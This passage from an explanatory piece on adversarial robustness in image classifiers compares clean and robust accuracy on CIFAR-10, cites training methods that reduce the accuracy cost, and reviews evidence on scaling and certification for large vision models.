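The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Ordinary training gives similar architectures about 95% to 96% clean accuracy, so the robust model loses roughly two points. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points and reached only 44% robust accuracy, under a weaker attack. A fixed trade-off would not allow both the loss in clean accuracy and the robust accuracy to improve this much. But the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% clean accuracy, about six points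 above the most robust model.

Training methods can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training without more data. For example, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, raised clean accuracy by leaving the most informative parts of each image unperturbed during training.

There is less evidence about margins in the largest vision models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 models trained on up to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. But the attacks were random noise, masks, image corruptions and similar changes, rather than searches for the nearest boundary point. Certificates offer little help so far, since Brau, Piras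 and colleagues (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026) know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
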